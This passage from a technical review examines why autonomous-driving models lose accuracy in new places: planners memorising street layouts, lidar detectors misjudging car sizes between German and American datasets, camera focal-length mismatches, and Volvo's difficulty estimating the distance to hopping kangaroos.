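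Some of these failures are slight. On a narrow road in Pittsburgh, two planners from the geographic split steered a few decimetres farther left than their counterparts, crossed the edge of the drivable area and scored 0 instead of 98. Departures of less than half a metre account for about half of DrivoR's loss. DiffusionDrive's failures are more serious, and plans that left the road by more than half a metre account for nearly half of its loss.

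### Roads that no camera can see

DiffusionDrive and LTF also output a map of their surroundings, which shows more directly what they have memorized. About 65% of the map area lies outside the camera images or behind an obstacle. The table gives DiffusionDrive's IoU for the visible and hidden parts.

| Map element | Original split, visible | Original split, hidden | Geographic split, visible | Geographic split, hidden |
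|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.659 | 0.654 | 0.538 | 0.480 |
| Walkway | 0.509 | 0.473 | 0.248 | 0.189 |
| Lane centre line | 0.324 | 0.354 | 0.129 | 0.097 |

A model can guess some hidden road by extending the visible parts, which is presumably how the geographic version reached 0.480. The original version drew hidden road about as well as visible road, and hidden lane centre lines slightly better than visible ones. It uses only the current sensor readings, so its extra accuracy must come from training drives at the same place.

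This kind of memory could help an operator whose cars keep returning to the same streets, much as a stored map would. But in one scene, the models from the original split reproduced the dataset's map even though the cameras showed something different. A remembered layout could similarly mislead a planner after roadworks.

DiffusionDrive, LTF and DrivoR all apparently learned something about particular places just from learning to plan paths. Training on maps doesn't cause the memorisation. When Poh and colleagues removed the map task, the drop in DiffusionDrive's score under the geographic split stayed at about 5.5 points, and LTF's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR never had a map task.

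### The same test on nuScenes

Poh and colleagues also trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that detects objects, draws a map and plans a path, on the original nuScenes split and on the geographic split of Lilja and colleagues.

| Score | Original split | Geographic split | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map mAP | 55.1 | 22.3 | −60% |
| Detection mAP | 41.8 | 32.8 | −22% |
| L2 error | 0.61 m | 0.76 m | +25% |
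| Collision rate | 0.08% | 0.79% | About ten times as high |

Detection scores fell much less than mapping scores, as we would expect from Yuan and colleagues' argument about moving objects, but they still fell by a fifth. Parked cars and familiar backgrounds may help a detector on streets it was trained on. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from NAVSIM because each version of SparseDrive was scored on a different test set. Harder streets in the geographic test set could explain part of every change in the table.

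The collision rates are again based on few frames. If each test set has about 6,000 frames, the number with collisions rises from roughly 5 to 47. Labelled nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so a few difficult scenes could account for most of the 47.

### Two experiments without Pittsburgh

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, reached a different conclusion about planners. They first measured how well a planner could drive from memory alone. The planner, DrivoR, condenses its camera images into lists of numbers before it plans a path. They stored these lists for the training scenes, together with the car's position. In the test, they switched the cameras off and gave DrivoR up to ten stored sets of lists from earlier drives within 20 metres. It also received the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command.

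This planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM without seeing any of the current traffic. The normal DrivoR scored 93.7, and a version with neither cameras nor memories scored 72.9. A high NAVSIM score therefore requires little more than the road layout and the car's motion at the start of a four-second plan. The result did not hold on Bench2Drive, a simulated test with longer routes and more interaction, where the planner with memories scored 34.7 and the one with cameras scored 61.0.

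An ordinary planner with working cameras may not need to remember the streets. To find out whether DrivoR relies on such memories, Löwens and colleagues removed every Pittsburgh scene from its training data and tested it only on Pittsburgh. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they held out two simulated towns from Bench2Drive, the driving score barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorised geography probably does not mainly explain DrivoR's performance.

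Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with other planners and found large losses. Their test used only recorded scenes, while Löwens and colleagues used the two-stage test of NAVSIMv2, which begins with recorded scenes and then adds artificial images of the street from positions off the recorded path. The NAVSIMv2 score, EPDMS, extends PDMS with checks such as lane keeping and obeying traffic lights.

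| Test scenes in Pittsburgh | Model | Score | Trained with Pittsburgh | Trained without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded and artificial | DrivoR | EPDMS | 39.0 | 42.7 | +3.7 |
| Recorded, NAVSIM test set | DiffusionDrive | PDMS | 85.8 | 75.0 | −10.8 |
| Recorded, NAVSIM test set | LTF | PDMS | 79.4 | 68.8 | −10.6 |
| Recorded, NAVSIM test set | Ego-MLP | PDMS | 55.4 | 52.1 | −3.3 |
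| Recorded, first stage of NAVSIMv2 | DiffusionDrive | EPDMS | 68.3 | 48.9 | −19.4 |
| Recorded, first stage of NAVSIMv2 | LTF | EPDMS | 62.3 | 46.4 | −15.9 |

Planners trained without Pittsburgh scored less than one point lower on the NAVSIM test set in the other three cities, so the smaller training set did not make them worse at driving in general. Ego-MLP's loss of 3.3 points suggests that some of the Pittsburgh loss is unrelated to recognising streets, and perhaps due to local speeds and manoeuvres.

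The difference in metrics is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Poh and colleagues found even larger losses with EPDMS. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either. Löwens and colleagues report keeping about 80% of their data and Poh and colleagues kept 91%, so if less data were the cause, Löwens and colleagues should have seen the larger loss. The tests also differ in that other cars replay their recorded motion in the one by Poh and colleagues but react to the planner in the one by Löwens and colleagues.

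The choice of planner could matter, since DrivoR lost the least under the geographic split. But in that experiment it still lost 9.1 points on recorded Pittsburgh scenes at places where a training drive had passed. It would be odd if it lost nothing on such scenes after training without any Pittsburgh data.

That leaves the artificial images as the most likely cause. They show the street from positions where the recording car did not drive, so remembering how it looks from the usual lane may not help much. Chance may also have contributed. The NAVSIMv2 test has only 174 recorded Pittsburgh scenes, from 19 drives, and the 95% interval for DiffusionDrive's loss on them is 12.0 to 28.9 points. With so few drives, a rise of 3.7 points could easily be noise, although noise alone would probably not hide a loss of 16 or 19 points.

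The decisive comparison is missing because neither team has reported results on recorded scenes alone for DrivoR trained without Pittsburgh data. Poh and colleagues didn't run LTF on the artificial images, and DiffusionDrive can't use them because they lack lidar data. Until someone fills these gaps, the losses on recorded scenes are the more relevant warning for moving a car to a new city, where it will receive real images.

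### New streets and new cities

A geographic split within cities seen in training tests a model on new streets, but the buildings, road markings, traffic and driving side are mostly familiar. Holding out a whole city, as Qian and colleagues did with Boston, makes all of these new at once.

Lilja and colleagues tested both situations on Argoverse 2. MapTRv2 scored 65.3 on the original split, 55.2 on new streets in known cities, and an average of 45.5 when they held out whole cities. The test streets differ between the three experiments, so the drops are approximate, but testing on new streets in known cities seems to have revealed only about half of the loss that a new city would bring. The result also depended on which cities they held out. MapTRv2 scored 48.8 in Pittsburgh, 47.2 in Miami and 40.5 in the remaining four cities.

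In the equivalent test on nuScenes, MapTRv2 scored 21.4 on average, compared with 26.7 on new streets. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because each version was tested in one Singapore district after training on Boston and at least one other Singapore district, so it had already trained on left-hand traffic.

New streets alone seem to account for most of the points the planners lost in Pittsburgh. When Poh and colleagues withheld only the test areas and kept other parts of Pittsburgh in the training data, DiffusionDrive lost 16.1 points and LTF lost 7.7 at places where a training drive had passed in the original split. When they withheld the whole city, DiffusionDrive lost 10.8 points and LTF lost 10.6. The two experiments used different test scenes, but they give little sign that training on other Pittsburgh streets helped much. Pittsburgh may be an easy city to hold out, because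 Boston and Las Vegas, which share its driving side and many of its road conventions, remained in the training data.

Remembered streets can also inflate the transfer gap. A reference model that has never trained on the test scenes may still have trained on the same streets, and remembering them gives it an advantage the source-only model lacks. A fairer reference model would train on target-city data from other streets.

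## Why does a different average car size break a 3D detector?

Detectors can memorise the usual size of a car. Lidar reaches only the sides of a car that face the sensor, so a detector has to estimate the rest of the box from the cars in its training data. A detector trained in Germany finds most American cars but draws boxes that are too small, and the usual scoring rule then counts those cars as missed. This size mismatch explains most of the drop in accuracy when lidar detectors move between German and American datasets. Between other datasets, differences in sensors and labelling rules often matter more.

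### Train in Germany, test in the United States

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic comparison. Wang and colleagues put five datasets into KITTI's format: KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo, Argoverse (from Miami and Pittsburgh) and Lyft (from Palo Alto). They trained two lidar detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR, on each dataset and tested them on all five. The table shows PointRCNN's average precision for cars, the single-class version of mAP, at an IoU threshold of 0.7. It covers only the easy cases, unobstructed cars within 30 metres.

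| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

On Waymo's test scenes, the KITTI-trained detector scored 11.9 and the Waymo-trained one 85.3. The opposite move was about as bad.

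Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold on KITTI to find out whether the detectors had missed the cars or only drawn badly fitting boxes around them. At thresholds below about 0.4, detectors trained on each of the five datasets scored about as well as the one trained on KITTI. The detectors were finding the cars, so the drop in accuracy came mainly from badly fitting boxes.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the size of each detected box with the car's true size, without changing the box's position or heading. The score rose from 11.9 to 77.1 for detectors trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, and from 13.1 to 78.2 for the reverse. Correcting the sizes alone closed about 90% of the gap in both directions.

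### How a small error in size becomes a miss

With height included, the typical car box from Hegde and colleagues is 3.90 by 1.60 by 1.56 metres in KITTI and 4.70 by 2.10 by 1.70 in Waymo. Suppose a detector centres a German-sized box perfectly on an American car. The smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one, so the overlap is the smaller volume and the combined extent is the larger:

IoU = (3.90 × 1.60 × 1.56) / (4.70 × 2.10 × 1.70) = 9.73 / 16.78 = 0.58.

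This IoU is below 0.7, so the benchmark counts both a missed car and a false alarm. IoU falls quickly because the errors in length, width and height multiply. A box only about 11% too small in every dimension already has an IoU of about 0.7.

The average box sizes that Wang and colleagues measured show why KITTI stands out. The last two columns give the IoU of perfectly aligned average boxes.

| Dataset | Length | Width | Height | IoU with KITTI's average box | IoU with Waymo's average box |
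|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 3.89 m | 1.62 m | 1.53 m | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Argoverse | 4.51 m | 1.96 m | 1.69 m | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| nuScenes | 4.64 m | 1.96 m | 1.73 m | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Lyft | 4.73 m | 1.91 m | 1.71 m | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Waymo | 4.80 m | 2.11 m | 1.79 m | 0.53 | 1.00 |

KITTI's average car box has an IoU below the 0.7 limit with the average box from every other dataset, while the other four are well above the limit when compared with Waymo's. Pedestrian boxes vary much less. The average pedestrian boxes from KITTI and Waymo have an IoU of 0.72, above the usual pedestrian limit of 0.5.

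A detector that scores 11.9 therefore still detects the cars but gets their size wrong, so the score doesn't mean that it misses nine out of ten. In the example above, the car extends 40 centimetres beyond the box at each end and 25 centimetres on each side, so a planner that relies on the box could pass too close. If the detector instead aligns its box with the car's visible rear and side, the IoU is still 0.58, but all the error is at the hidden front and side, and the car extends 80 centimetres beyond the front of the box.

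A detector trained on American cars has the opposite problem in Germany. Its boxes are too large, so the vehicle might brake for a parked car that isn't in its way, or stop at a gap that is wide enough to drive through. The benchmark penalises oversized and undersized boxes equally, although undersized boxes are usually more dangerous.

### Does the detector measure cars or remember them?

Later detectors have the same weakness. In *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained PV-RCNN on Waymo and tested it on KITTI's easy cases. It scored 25.1, while a version trained on KITTI scored 91.2. The team also compared errors in each dimension. From behind, lidar covers a car's full width but little of its length, so a detector that measured cars should get the width right more often. The absolute errors in width and length were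 similar, which suggests that the detectors relied heavily on sizes learned in training.

Eskandar (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, found more direct evidence. Many detectors start from a template box, or anchor, and predict how each real box differs from it. Eskandar trained one such detector, SECOND, on Waymo and then changed only its anchor size when testing it on KITTI. The score for cars rose from 16.4 to 66.8 without retraining. From Waymo to nuScenes, where average car sizes are close, the same change raised the score only from 18.7 to 21.3.

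The 66.8 is an optimistic estimate, because Eskandar chose the anchor by trying different sizes on labelled KITTI scenes. The best anchor was always smaller than the one used in training, even when the target cars were larger, so changing it must correct for something besides car size. Removing anchors doesn't solve the problem. CenterPoint, which has none, scored only 13.9 on KITTI after training on Waymo.

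### Statistical normalisation

Wang and colleagues proposed a simple remedy that needs the average car size in the target area but no labelled scenes from there. Statistical normalisation changes the training data in four steps:

1. Subtract the average car size in the source data from the average in the target data. From KITTI to Waymo, the difference is 0.91 metres in length, 0.49 in width and 0.26 in height.
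2. Add this difference to every labelled car box in the source data. A German car 4.00 metres long becomes 4.91 metres long.
3. Stretch the lidar points inside the old box to fill the new one. In this example, distances along the car grow by 23%.
4. Continue training the existing detector on the altered scenes.

The results below are for the same easy cases as before, with the reference model trained on the target dataset.

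| Transfer | Before | After | Reference | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 68% |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 38.1 | 43% |
| KITTI to Lyft | 51.8 | 73.3 | 87.3 | 61% |
| KITTI to Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 85.3 | 56% |
| Argoverse to KITTI | 33.9 | 46.1 | 82.5 | 25% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 13.4 | 35.6 | 82.5 | 32% |
| Lyft to KITTI | 39.4 | 72.1 | 82.5 | 76% |
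| Waymo to KITTI | 13.1 | 48.7 | 82.5 | 51% |

Normalisation closed about half of the gap between KITTI and Waymo, compared with about 90% when Wang and colleagues supplied the true size of every car. Some of this difference is unavoidable because shifting the average size doesn't provide the size of each car.

An even simpler fix is to leave the detector unchanged and adjust its predicted boxes by the difference in average car size. For Waymo to KITTI, this lowered the score from 13.1 to 3.9. The detector had already drawn somewhat smaller boxes around the German cars, so subtracting the full difference made the boxes too small. Detectors evidently combine sizes learned in training with information from the lidar points. For KITTI to Waymo, the same fix raised the score for boxes seen from above from 45.2 to 86.1, but the 3D score reached only 16.2. The remaining error must have been in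 the boxes' height or vertical position.

Normalisation had little to correct between the other four datasets. Wang and colleagues report that it raised the score from 64.7 to 66.4 for transfer from Lyft to Waymo and lowered it from 21.8 to 18.6 for transfer from Argoverse to nuScenes. *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026), on detecting road users from fixed roadside lidar, cites their finding about size as a reason to take size into account when processing trucks and pedestrians.

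### Larger cars or different labels?

The average car size in a dataset depends on the labelling rules as well as on the cars. Wang and colleagues repeated their size normalisation using average car sizes from sales figures, which an operator could obtain before driving in a new country. The average new car was 5.15 metres long and 1.93 metres wide in the United States, and 4.40 by 1.79 metres in Germany. For transfer from KITTI to Lyft, the sales figures worked almost as well as the dataset averages, scoring 69.9 compared with 73.3. For KITTI to Waymo, they scored only 22.8, compared with 53.3 for the dataset averages.

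Width may explain the poor result on Waymo. American and German cars differed in width by 0.14 metres in the sales figures, but the average Waymo and KITTI boxes differ by 0.49 metres. Age doesn't easily explain why Waymo's average box is 0.18 metres wider but 0.35 metres shorter than the average new American car, even though cars on the road are older than those in showrooms and KITTI dates from 2011. Waymo's annotators may have drawn looser boxes or included the mirrors, in which case some of the difference in "car size" comes from the labelling.

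The definition of a car also varies between datasets. Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, nuScenes labels some of them as trucks, and Waymo puts all kinds of vehicles in one class. A detector trained on Waymo may therefore classify a truck as a car, which counts as a false alarm on KITTI.

These definitions can change the average car length as much as a change of continent does. Wang and colleagues give the average nuScenes car a length of 4.64 metres, while Lu and colleagues give 5.43, probably because they include trucks and buses in the class. The difference of 0.79 metres is about the same as that between the typical KITTI and Waymo boxes. It also makes the average nuScenes car longer than the average Waymo car, which is 4.81 metres in the same table, instead of shorter.

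Detectors have a similar problem with cyclists. Waymo labels a bicycle only if someone is riding it, and its average cyclist box is 1.77 metres high. The average in nuScenes is 1.38 metres, presumably because many of its bicycles have no rider. Lu and colleagues trained one detector on nuScenes and Lyft, after aligning their coordinates and classes with Waymo's, and compared it with another trained on Waymo. The nuScenes and Lyft detector scored 15 points lower for cars (63.8 against 78.8) and 41.5 points lower for cyclists (20.0 against 61.5). Cyclists are also rare in all three datasets, so the labelling rule is unlikely to be the only cause.

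### What a different lidar changes

Wang and colleagues counted an average of 1,356 lidar points per car in Waymo, 838 in KITTI and only 86 in nuScenes. Their classifier identified the dataset from the points on a single car at least 97% of the time. Given only box dimensions, a classifier recognised KITTI cars 82% of the time and did much worse on cars from the other datasets. Sensor differences are thus easier to detect than differences in car size, but correcting the size alone still closed most of the performance gap between KITTI and Waymo.

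Eskandar deleted scan lines from KITTI to isolate the effect of the number of laser beams, keeping the streets, cars and labels the same. The table compares the scores of PV-RCNN trained on all 64 lines with those of a reference model trained on the thinned scans.

| Test scans | Class | Trained on 64 lines | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 lines | Cars | 77.6 | 81.5 |
| 32 lines | Pedestrians | 54.0 | 51.8 |
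| 16 lines | Cars | 54.1 | 72.7 |
| 16 lines | Pedestrians | 27.1 | 53.1 |

Halving the number of lidar lines did little harm, but cutting them to a quarter lowered the detector's score by about a quarter of the reference score for cars and half for pedestrians. Moving to a denser sensor is easier. Every detector Eskandar trained on 16 lines scored higher on 64-line scans than on 16-line scans. Real sensors also differ in ways this test doesn't cover, including spin rate, the vertical angles of the beams and the number of lidars on the roof (*Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, 2026).

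Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, tested a real change of sensors while keeping the country and labelling rules the same. They recorded Japanese streets with a robotaxi, whose main lidar is on the roof, and an autonomous bus, whose lidars are at the front, rear and front corners. A detector trained on taxi data reached an mAP of 53.1 on the bus data, compared with 62.0 for one trained on bus data.

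On the other vehicle, the taxi-trained detector scored 72.0 for cars, close to the 75.0 of a detector trained on both vehicles' data, but only 36.4 for buses, compared with 86.6. However, it scored only 49.7 for buses even on its own vehicle, so it may have had too few good examples of them. An operator that changes vehicles and cities at the same time could easily blame the new city for such a loss.

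The lidar's mounting height and the dataset's coordinate system also matter, because some datasets measure height from the lidar and others from the ground. Hegde and colleagues lower Waymo's points and boxes by 1.6 metres so that the ground lines up with KITTI's. Without this step, a detector could place an otherwise correct box 1.6 metres too high or too low. For a car 1.7 metres tall, the predicted and true boxes would overlap by only 10 centimetres in height, giving an IoU of 0.03.

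Poorly fitting boxes are still common in 2026, but they no longer explain most of the loss in every test. *GeoPillars* (2026) trained lidar detectors in a simulator and tested them on nuScenes. In the simulator, 81% to 89% of the boxes that passed an IoU limit of 0.5 also passed 0.7, but only 35% to 54% did on nuScenes. That drop would roughly halve the score at the stricter limit. The full-resolution detectors kept only 6% to 8% of their simulator scores, so most of the loss must have come from missed cars and false alarms.

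### Why cameras transfer even worse

Camera-based detectors depend on the camera's focal length, which determines how large an object looks in the image:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance.

*MAGneT-3D* (Kotb, Meier and colleagues, 2026) lists the front camera's focal length as 1,266 pixels in nuScenes and 2,059 in Waymo. A car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away is therefore 114 pixels wide in a nuScenes image and 185 in a Waymo image. A detector that had learned the relationship between pixel width and distance only from nuScenes would place the Waymo car about 12 metres away, an error of about 8 metres, which matters far more than a difference in car size.

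Zheng, Liu and colleagues showed in *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment* (2023) that a difference in focal length can ruin a transfer even within one city. KITTI and KITTI-360 both come from Karlsruhe, but a camera detector trained on KITTI-360 scored an mAP of only 3.2 on KITTI. After the researchers resized all images to a common focal length, it scored 34.6, slightly more than a detector trained on KITTI itself.

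Zheng and colleagues also corrected for the camera's position and for the point on the vehicle from which each dataset measures distance. With all three corrections, the average score of a detector trained on nuScenes rose from 0.7 to 30.2 across five other datasets. Detectors trained on those datasets averaged 43.7, so the corrections closed about two thirds of the gap. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because they chose the coordinate adjustments that gave the best scores. Their metric also tolerates errors in distance and uses an IoU limit of 0.5 for vehicles, so it is less sensitive to car size than the one in the German-American study.

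Recent detectors still lose most of their accuracy when the camera changes. Kotb and colleagues trained detectors on video from a single camera and compared them across datasets. The scores below are mAP with nuScenes matching rules, which ignore box size.

| Detector | Tested on | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | Waymo | 4.8 | 34.5 |
| StreamPETR | Lyft | 5.0 | 27.8 |
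| MAGneT-3D | Waymo | 10.1 | 34.5 |
| MAGneT-3D | Lyft | 14.3 | 32.5 |

StreamPETR searches for objects from a fixed set of starting positions that it learns in training. After training on nuScenes, these positions cluster within the 70-degree field of view of that dataset's camera. ONCE, a Chinese dataset, uses a wider camera, and its labelled objects spread over about 92 degrees. StreamPETR's detections covered only 73 degrees, so it missed objects near the edges of the image.

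MAGneT-3D instead derives its starting positions from each new image and estimates distance relative to the focal length. This roughly doubled the average mAP on unfamiliar datasets, from 6.0 to 12.3, but detectors trained on the test data still scored far higher.

The country where a dataset was recorded did not predict these losses well. The nuScenes-trained StreamPETR scored 8.2 on the Chinese dataset ONCE, higher than on either American dataset, although nuScenes includes Boston and has no Chinese streets. ONCE may simply be easier, but Kotb and colleagues did not train a reference model on it to check.

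*WildDet3D* (2026) was trained on a collection that includes KITTI, nuScenes and indoor scenes. It reached an average precision of 43.4 on Argoverse 2 without training on it, compared with 14.8 for an earlier model. Its training data already included American cars, so the result is better evidence of transfer to new cameras than to new car sizes.

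## Why did kangaroos confuse Volvo's system, and what of other unfamiliar animals and vehicles?

In 2017 Volvo's staff in Australia said that their animal detection system overestimated the distance to a kangaroo in mid-hop. This is probably because a camera system can use the point where an animal's feet meet the road to estimate its distance, and a hopping kangaroo's feet are in the air. Volvo has not published its algorithm or any error rates, so this explanation is an inference from a few remarks. Other unfamiliar animals and vehicles cause different errors, as a detector may miss them altogether or mislabel them.

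### What Volvo tested

GoAuto's *Volvo readying roo recognition* (2013) quotes a Volvo manager who thought the planned system would only need calibration to recognise Australian animals. In CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, however, Volvo safety engineer Martin Magnusson says the first version would focus on moose and cows, which do the most harm to people in the car, and would not help with kangaroos.

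In 2015 a Volvo team went to the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve near Canberra to film kangaroos beside the road. Volvo described the work as research towards a system that would warn the driver at highway speeds and then brake. The research extended City Safety, Volvo's existing collision-avoidance system, which uses radar to scan for moving objects and a camera to work out which way they are heading. Magnusson noted that kangaroos are smaller and more erratic than the moose, reindeer and cows Volvo had studied in Sweden.

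According to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017), Volvo told Australia's public broadcaster, ABC, in an interview that 18 months of study had not produced a reliable way to detect kangaroos. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, said that when a kangaroo is in the air, "it actually looks like it's further away, then it lands and it ...". He also said that a kangaroo has a different shape when it sits, stands or moves (Matthews, 2017).

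The function that struggled with kangaroos was emergency braking in cars driven by people, and the kangaroo version of it was still in development. BBC News' *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*, despite its headline, names the 2017 S90 and XC90 and their Large Animal Detection, which looks for deer, elk and caribou. Pickett also told ABC that the problem would not delay driverless cars in Australia. Many retellings still turned this into a failure of finished self-driving cars. Gilboy's *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* does so in its title, and the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020) describes tests of "automated driving systems".

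There is little evidence even for that narrower claim. Nobody outside Volvo knows how many kangaroos the system missed, at what distances, or how well it detected moose under the same conditions, so outsiders can't calculate the transfer gap.

### How a hop can change the estimated distance

Matthews reports that the system used the ground as a reference point, and FleetOwner's *Kangaroos, road chaos challenge driverless technology* (2017) attributes the same explanation to Pickett. Simple geometry shows how this could cause errors, though Volvo's software may work differently.

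Take a single camera that looks straight ahead over flat ground. The feet of a standing animal appear below the horizon by

y = f × h / Z,

where y is in pixels, f is the focal length in pixels, h is the camera's height and Z is the distance to the animal. Software that knows f and h can measure y and solve for the distance, Z = f × h / y. If the animal is a height D above the ground, its feet appear only f × (h − D) / Z pixels below the horizon. The software still assumes that they touch the road, so it calculates

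estimated distance = Z × h / (h − D).

If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo 40 metres away is half a metre off the ground, the estimated distance is 40 × 1.4 / 0.9, or 62 metres. When the kangaroo lands, the estimate returns to 40 metres. This 22-metre error comes from a shift of only 16 pixels in an image from the nuScenes front camera, which has a focal length of 1,266 pixels.

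| Height of the feet above the road | Estimated distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 40 m | None |
| 0.1 m | 43 m | 8% |
| 0.25 m | 49 m | 22% |
| 0.5 m | 62 m | 56% |
| 1.0 m | 140 m | 250% |

The percentages are the same at any distance. Gilboy points out that a moose walking across the road keeps some of its feet on the ground, so tests on moose would not have revealed the problem.

The error in speed may matter more than the error in distance. A half-metre hop lasts about 0.64 seconds. If a car approaches at 60 km/h, the true distance falls steadily from 40 metres to 35 at the top of the hop and 29 on landing, while the estimate rises from 40 to 54 and then drops to 29. The kangaroo seems to move away and then come back at more than 250 km/h. Braking software that waits for a consistent closing speed would lose most of the hop's 0.64 seconds. Volvo gives reaction times of 0.05 seconds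 for its computer and about 1.2 seconds for a human, so a delay of one hop would use up over half of the computer's advantage.

FleetOwner goes further than Pickett and reports that the kangaroo seems closer than it really is when it lands. This doesn't follow from the geometry, which gives the correct distance for an animal on flat ground. The kangaroo would seem closer only compared with when it was in the air.

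The ground method may not fully explain the problem, for two reasons. First, Volvo's system also had radar, which measures distance without reference to the road. Perhaps the camera had to confirm what the radar found, and the two positions didn't match, but Volvo hasn't explained this. Second, the ground method is fragile for every kind of object. If the car's nose tilts by one degree, the estimate for an animal 40 metres away changes to about 27 or 80 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. A production system presumably corrects for this or also relies on other cues.

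Apparent size is one such cue, and it also fails for kangaroos. If the software expects an animal 1.5 metres tall, a kangaroo crouching at 1 metre will appear to be 60 metres away when it is actually 40, even with its feet on the ground. Pickett's remark about changing shapes fits this explanation as well as it fits a problem with recognition.

### What better distance sensors leave unsolved

Lidar and radar measure distance by timing a pulse's round trip. A reflection from 40 metres away returns after 267 billionths of a second whether the animal is standing or in the air. Many radars also use the change in frequency of the reflected wave to measure how fast an object is approaching.

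Stereo vision uses two cameras a known distance apart. The same object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and its distance is

Z = f × B / d,

where B is the gap between the cameras and d is the difference in position in pixels. A hop moves the kangaroo up by the same amount in both images and leaves d unchanged. The method has its own weakness at long range. With cameras 30 centimetres apart and the same focal length as before, d is only 9.5 pixels at 40 metres, so an error of one pixel changes the estimate by 4 or 5 metres. That is still much better than 22.

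All three sensors measure the distance to an object correctly, but the system still has to identify the object and predict where it will go. *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which concentrates on stray cows and dogs in India, uses a simple rule. If an animal is in the car's lane, the software sends a stop signal. If it is beside the lane, the software tracks it and sends the signal only when the animal is near and moving towards the lane. The rule suits a cow that walks slowly onto the road, but a kangaroo can be standing still on the verge and in the lane a second later, which leaves the software almost no movement to track.

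Better sensors also cost money, and carmakers don't always keep them. The EX90 brought lidar to Volvo's Australian range in 2024, but Smy's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* reports that Volvo dropped it for 2026. Volvo Cars' *EX90 and ES90 vehicles without lidar* attributes the change to customer demand and limited hardware supply. Volvo has since added a warning about large animals near the road. Anderson's *Volvo's New OTA Update Will Warn You About Dangers You Can't See* describes it as part of a set of alerts based on data shared between connected cars and traffic authorities. Volvo Cars says the new alerts will be available in Europe, the United States and Canada.

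### Training a detector on animals that cameras rarely record

Most kangaroo collisions happen at dusk or at night, with the animal coming from either side. Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi (2018), in *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks*, point out that an earlier detector for moose and deer was trained only on side views of fully visible animals in daylight. They had too few real recordings of kangaroos in traffic to train on, so they made artificial ones. They recorded how kangaroos stand, walk and hop, applied these movements to a 3D model and placed it in simulated highway scenes. This produced 17,000 depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour.

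They trained two neural networks on these images, one with 5 convolutional layers and the other with 13. As a baseline, they used an older type of detector that looks for hand-designed outline features, similar to earlier deer and moose detectors. They tested all three on simulated scenes not used in training and on more than 250 real depth images of kangaroos, taken at night in an urban setting.

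| Detector | Average precision, simulated | Average precision, real |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | 54.5 | 20.0 |
| Network with 5 layers | 89.3 | 54.7 |
| Network with 13 layers | 92.1 | 86.2 |

The two networks differ by less than 3 points in simulation but by more than 31 on real images, so someone comparing only their simulated scores would have seen little reason to prefer one over the other.

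The score of 86.2 is impressive for a network that had never trained on a real kangaroo, but it doesn't show how well the network would work on a highway. The real images came from a Microsoft Kinect, a gaming sensor with a range of a few metres. Every real image was chosen because it contained a kangaroo, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on empty roads. The better network processed 9 images a second, so a car at 100 km/h would travel about 3 metres between images.

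The best record of what local data adds is a study of the cassowary, a large flightless bird also found in Australia. Li, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Endangered Alert*, set up roadside cameras in Far North Queensland that switched on a warning sign when a cassowary came near. Over the trial they recorded more than 60,000 vehicles but an average of only 17 cassowaries a week.

They trained their first detector on artificial images, made by cutting cassowaries out of 89 internet photographs and pasting them onto views of the site. New training images then came from the detector's own detections, which a larger model on a remote server labelled automatically. Li and colleagues later tested every version on the same field images. The table gives the share of frames in which each version found the bird, averaged over sightings, with false alarms held below 0.4% of the frames without a cassowary.

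| Version trained on | Up to 100 m away | 100 to 200 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February (artificial images only) | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 18 March | 19.4% | 10.6% |
| 17 April | 71.3% | 25.7% |
| 18 June | 78.5% | 30.0% |

Internet photographs alone were almost useless, but two or three months of local images made the detector work at short range. At longer range, it still missed the bird in most frames.

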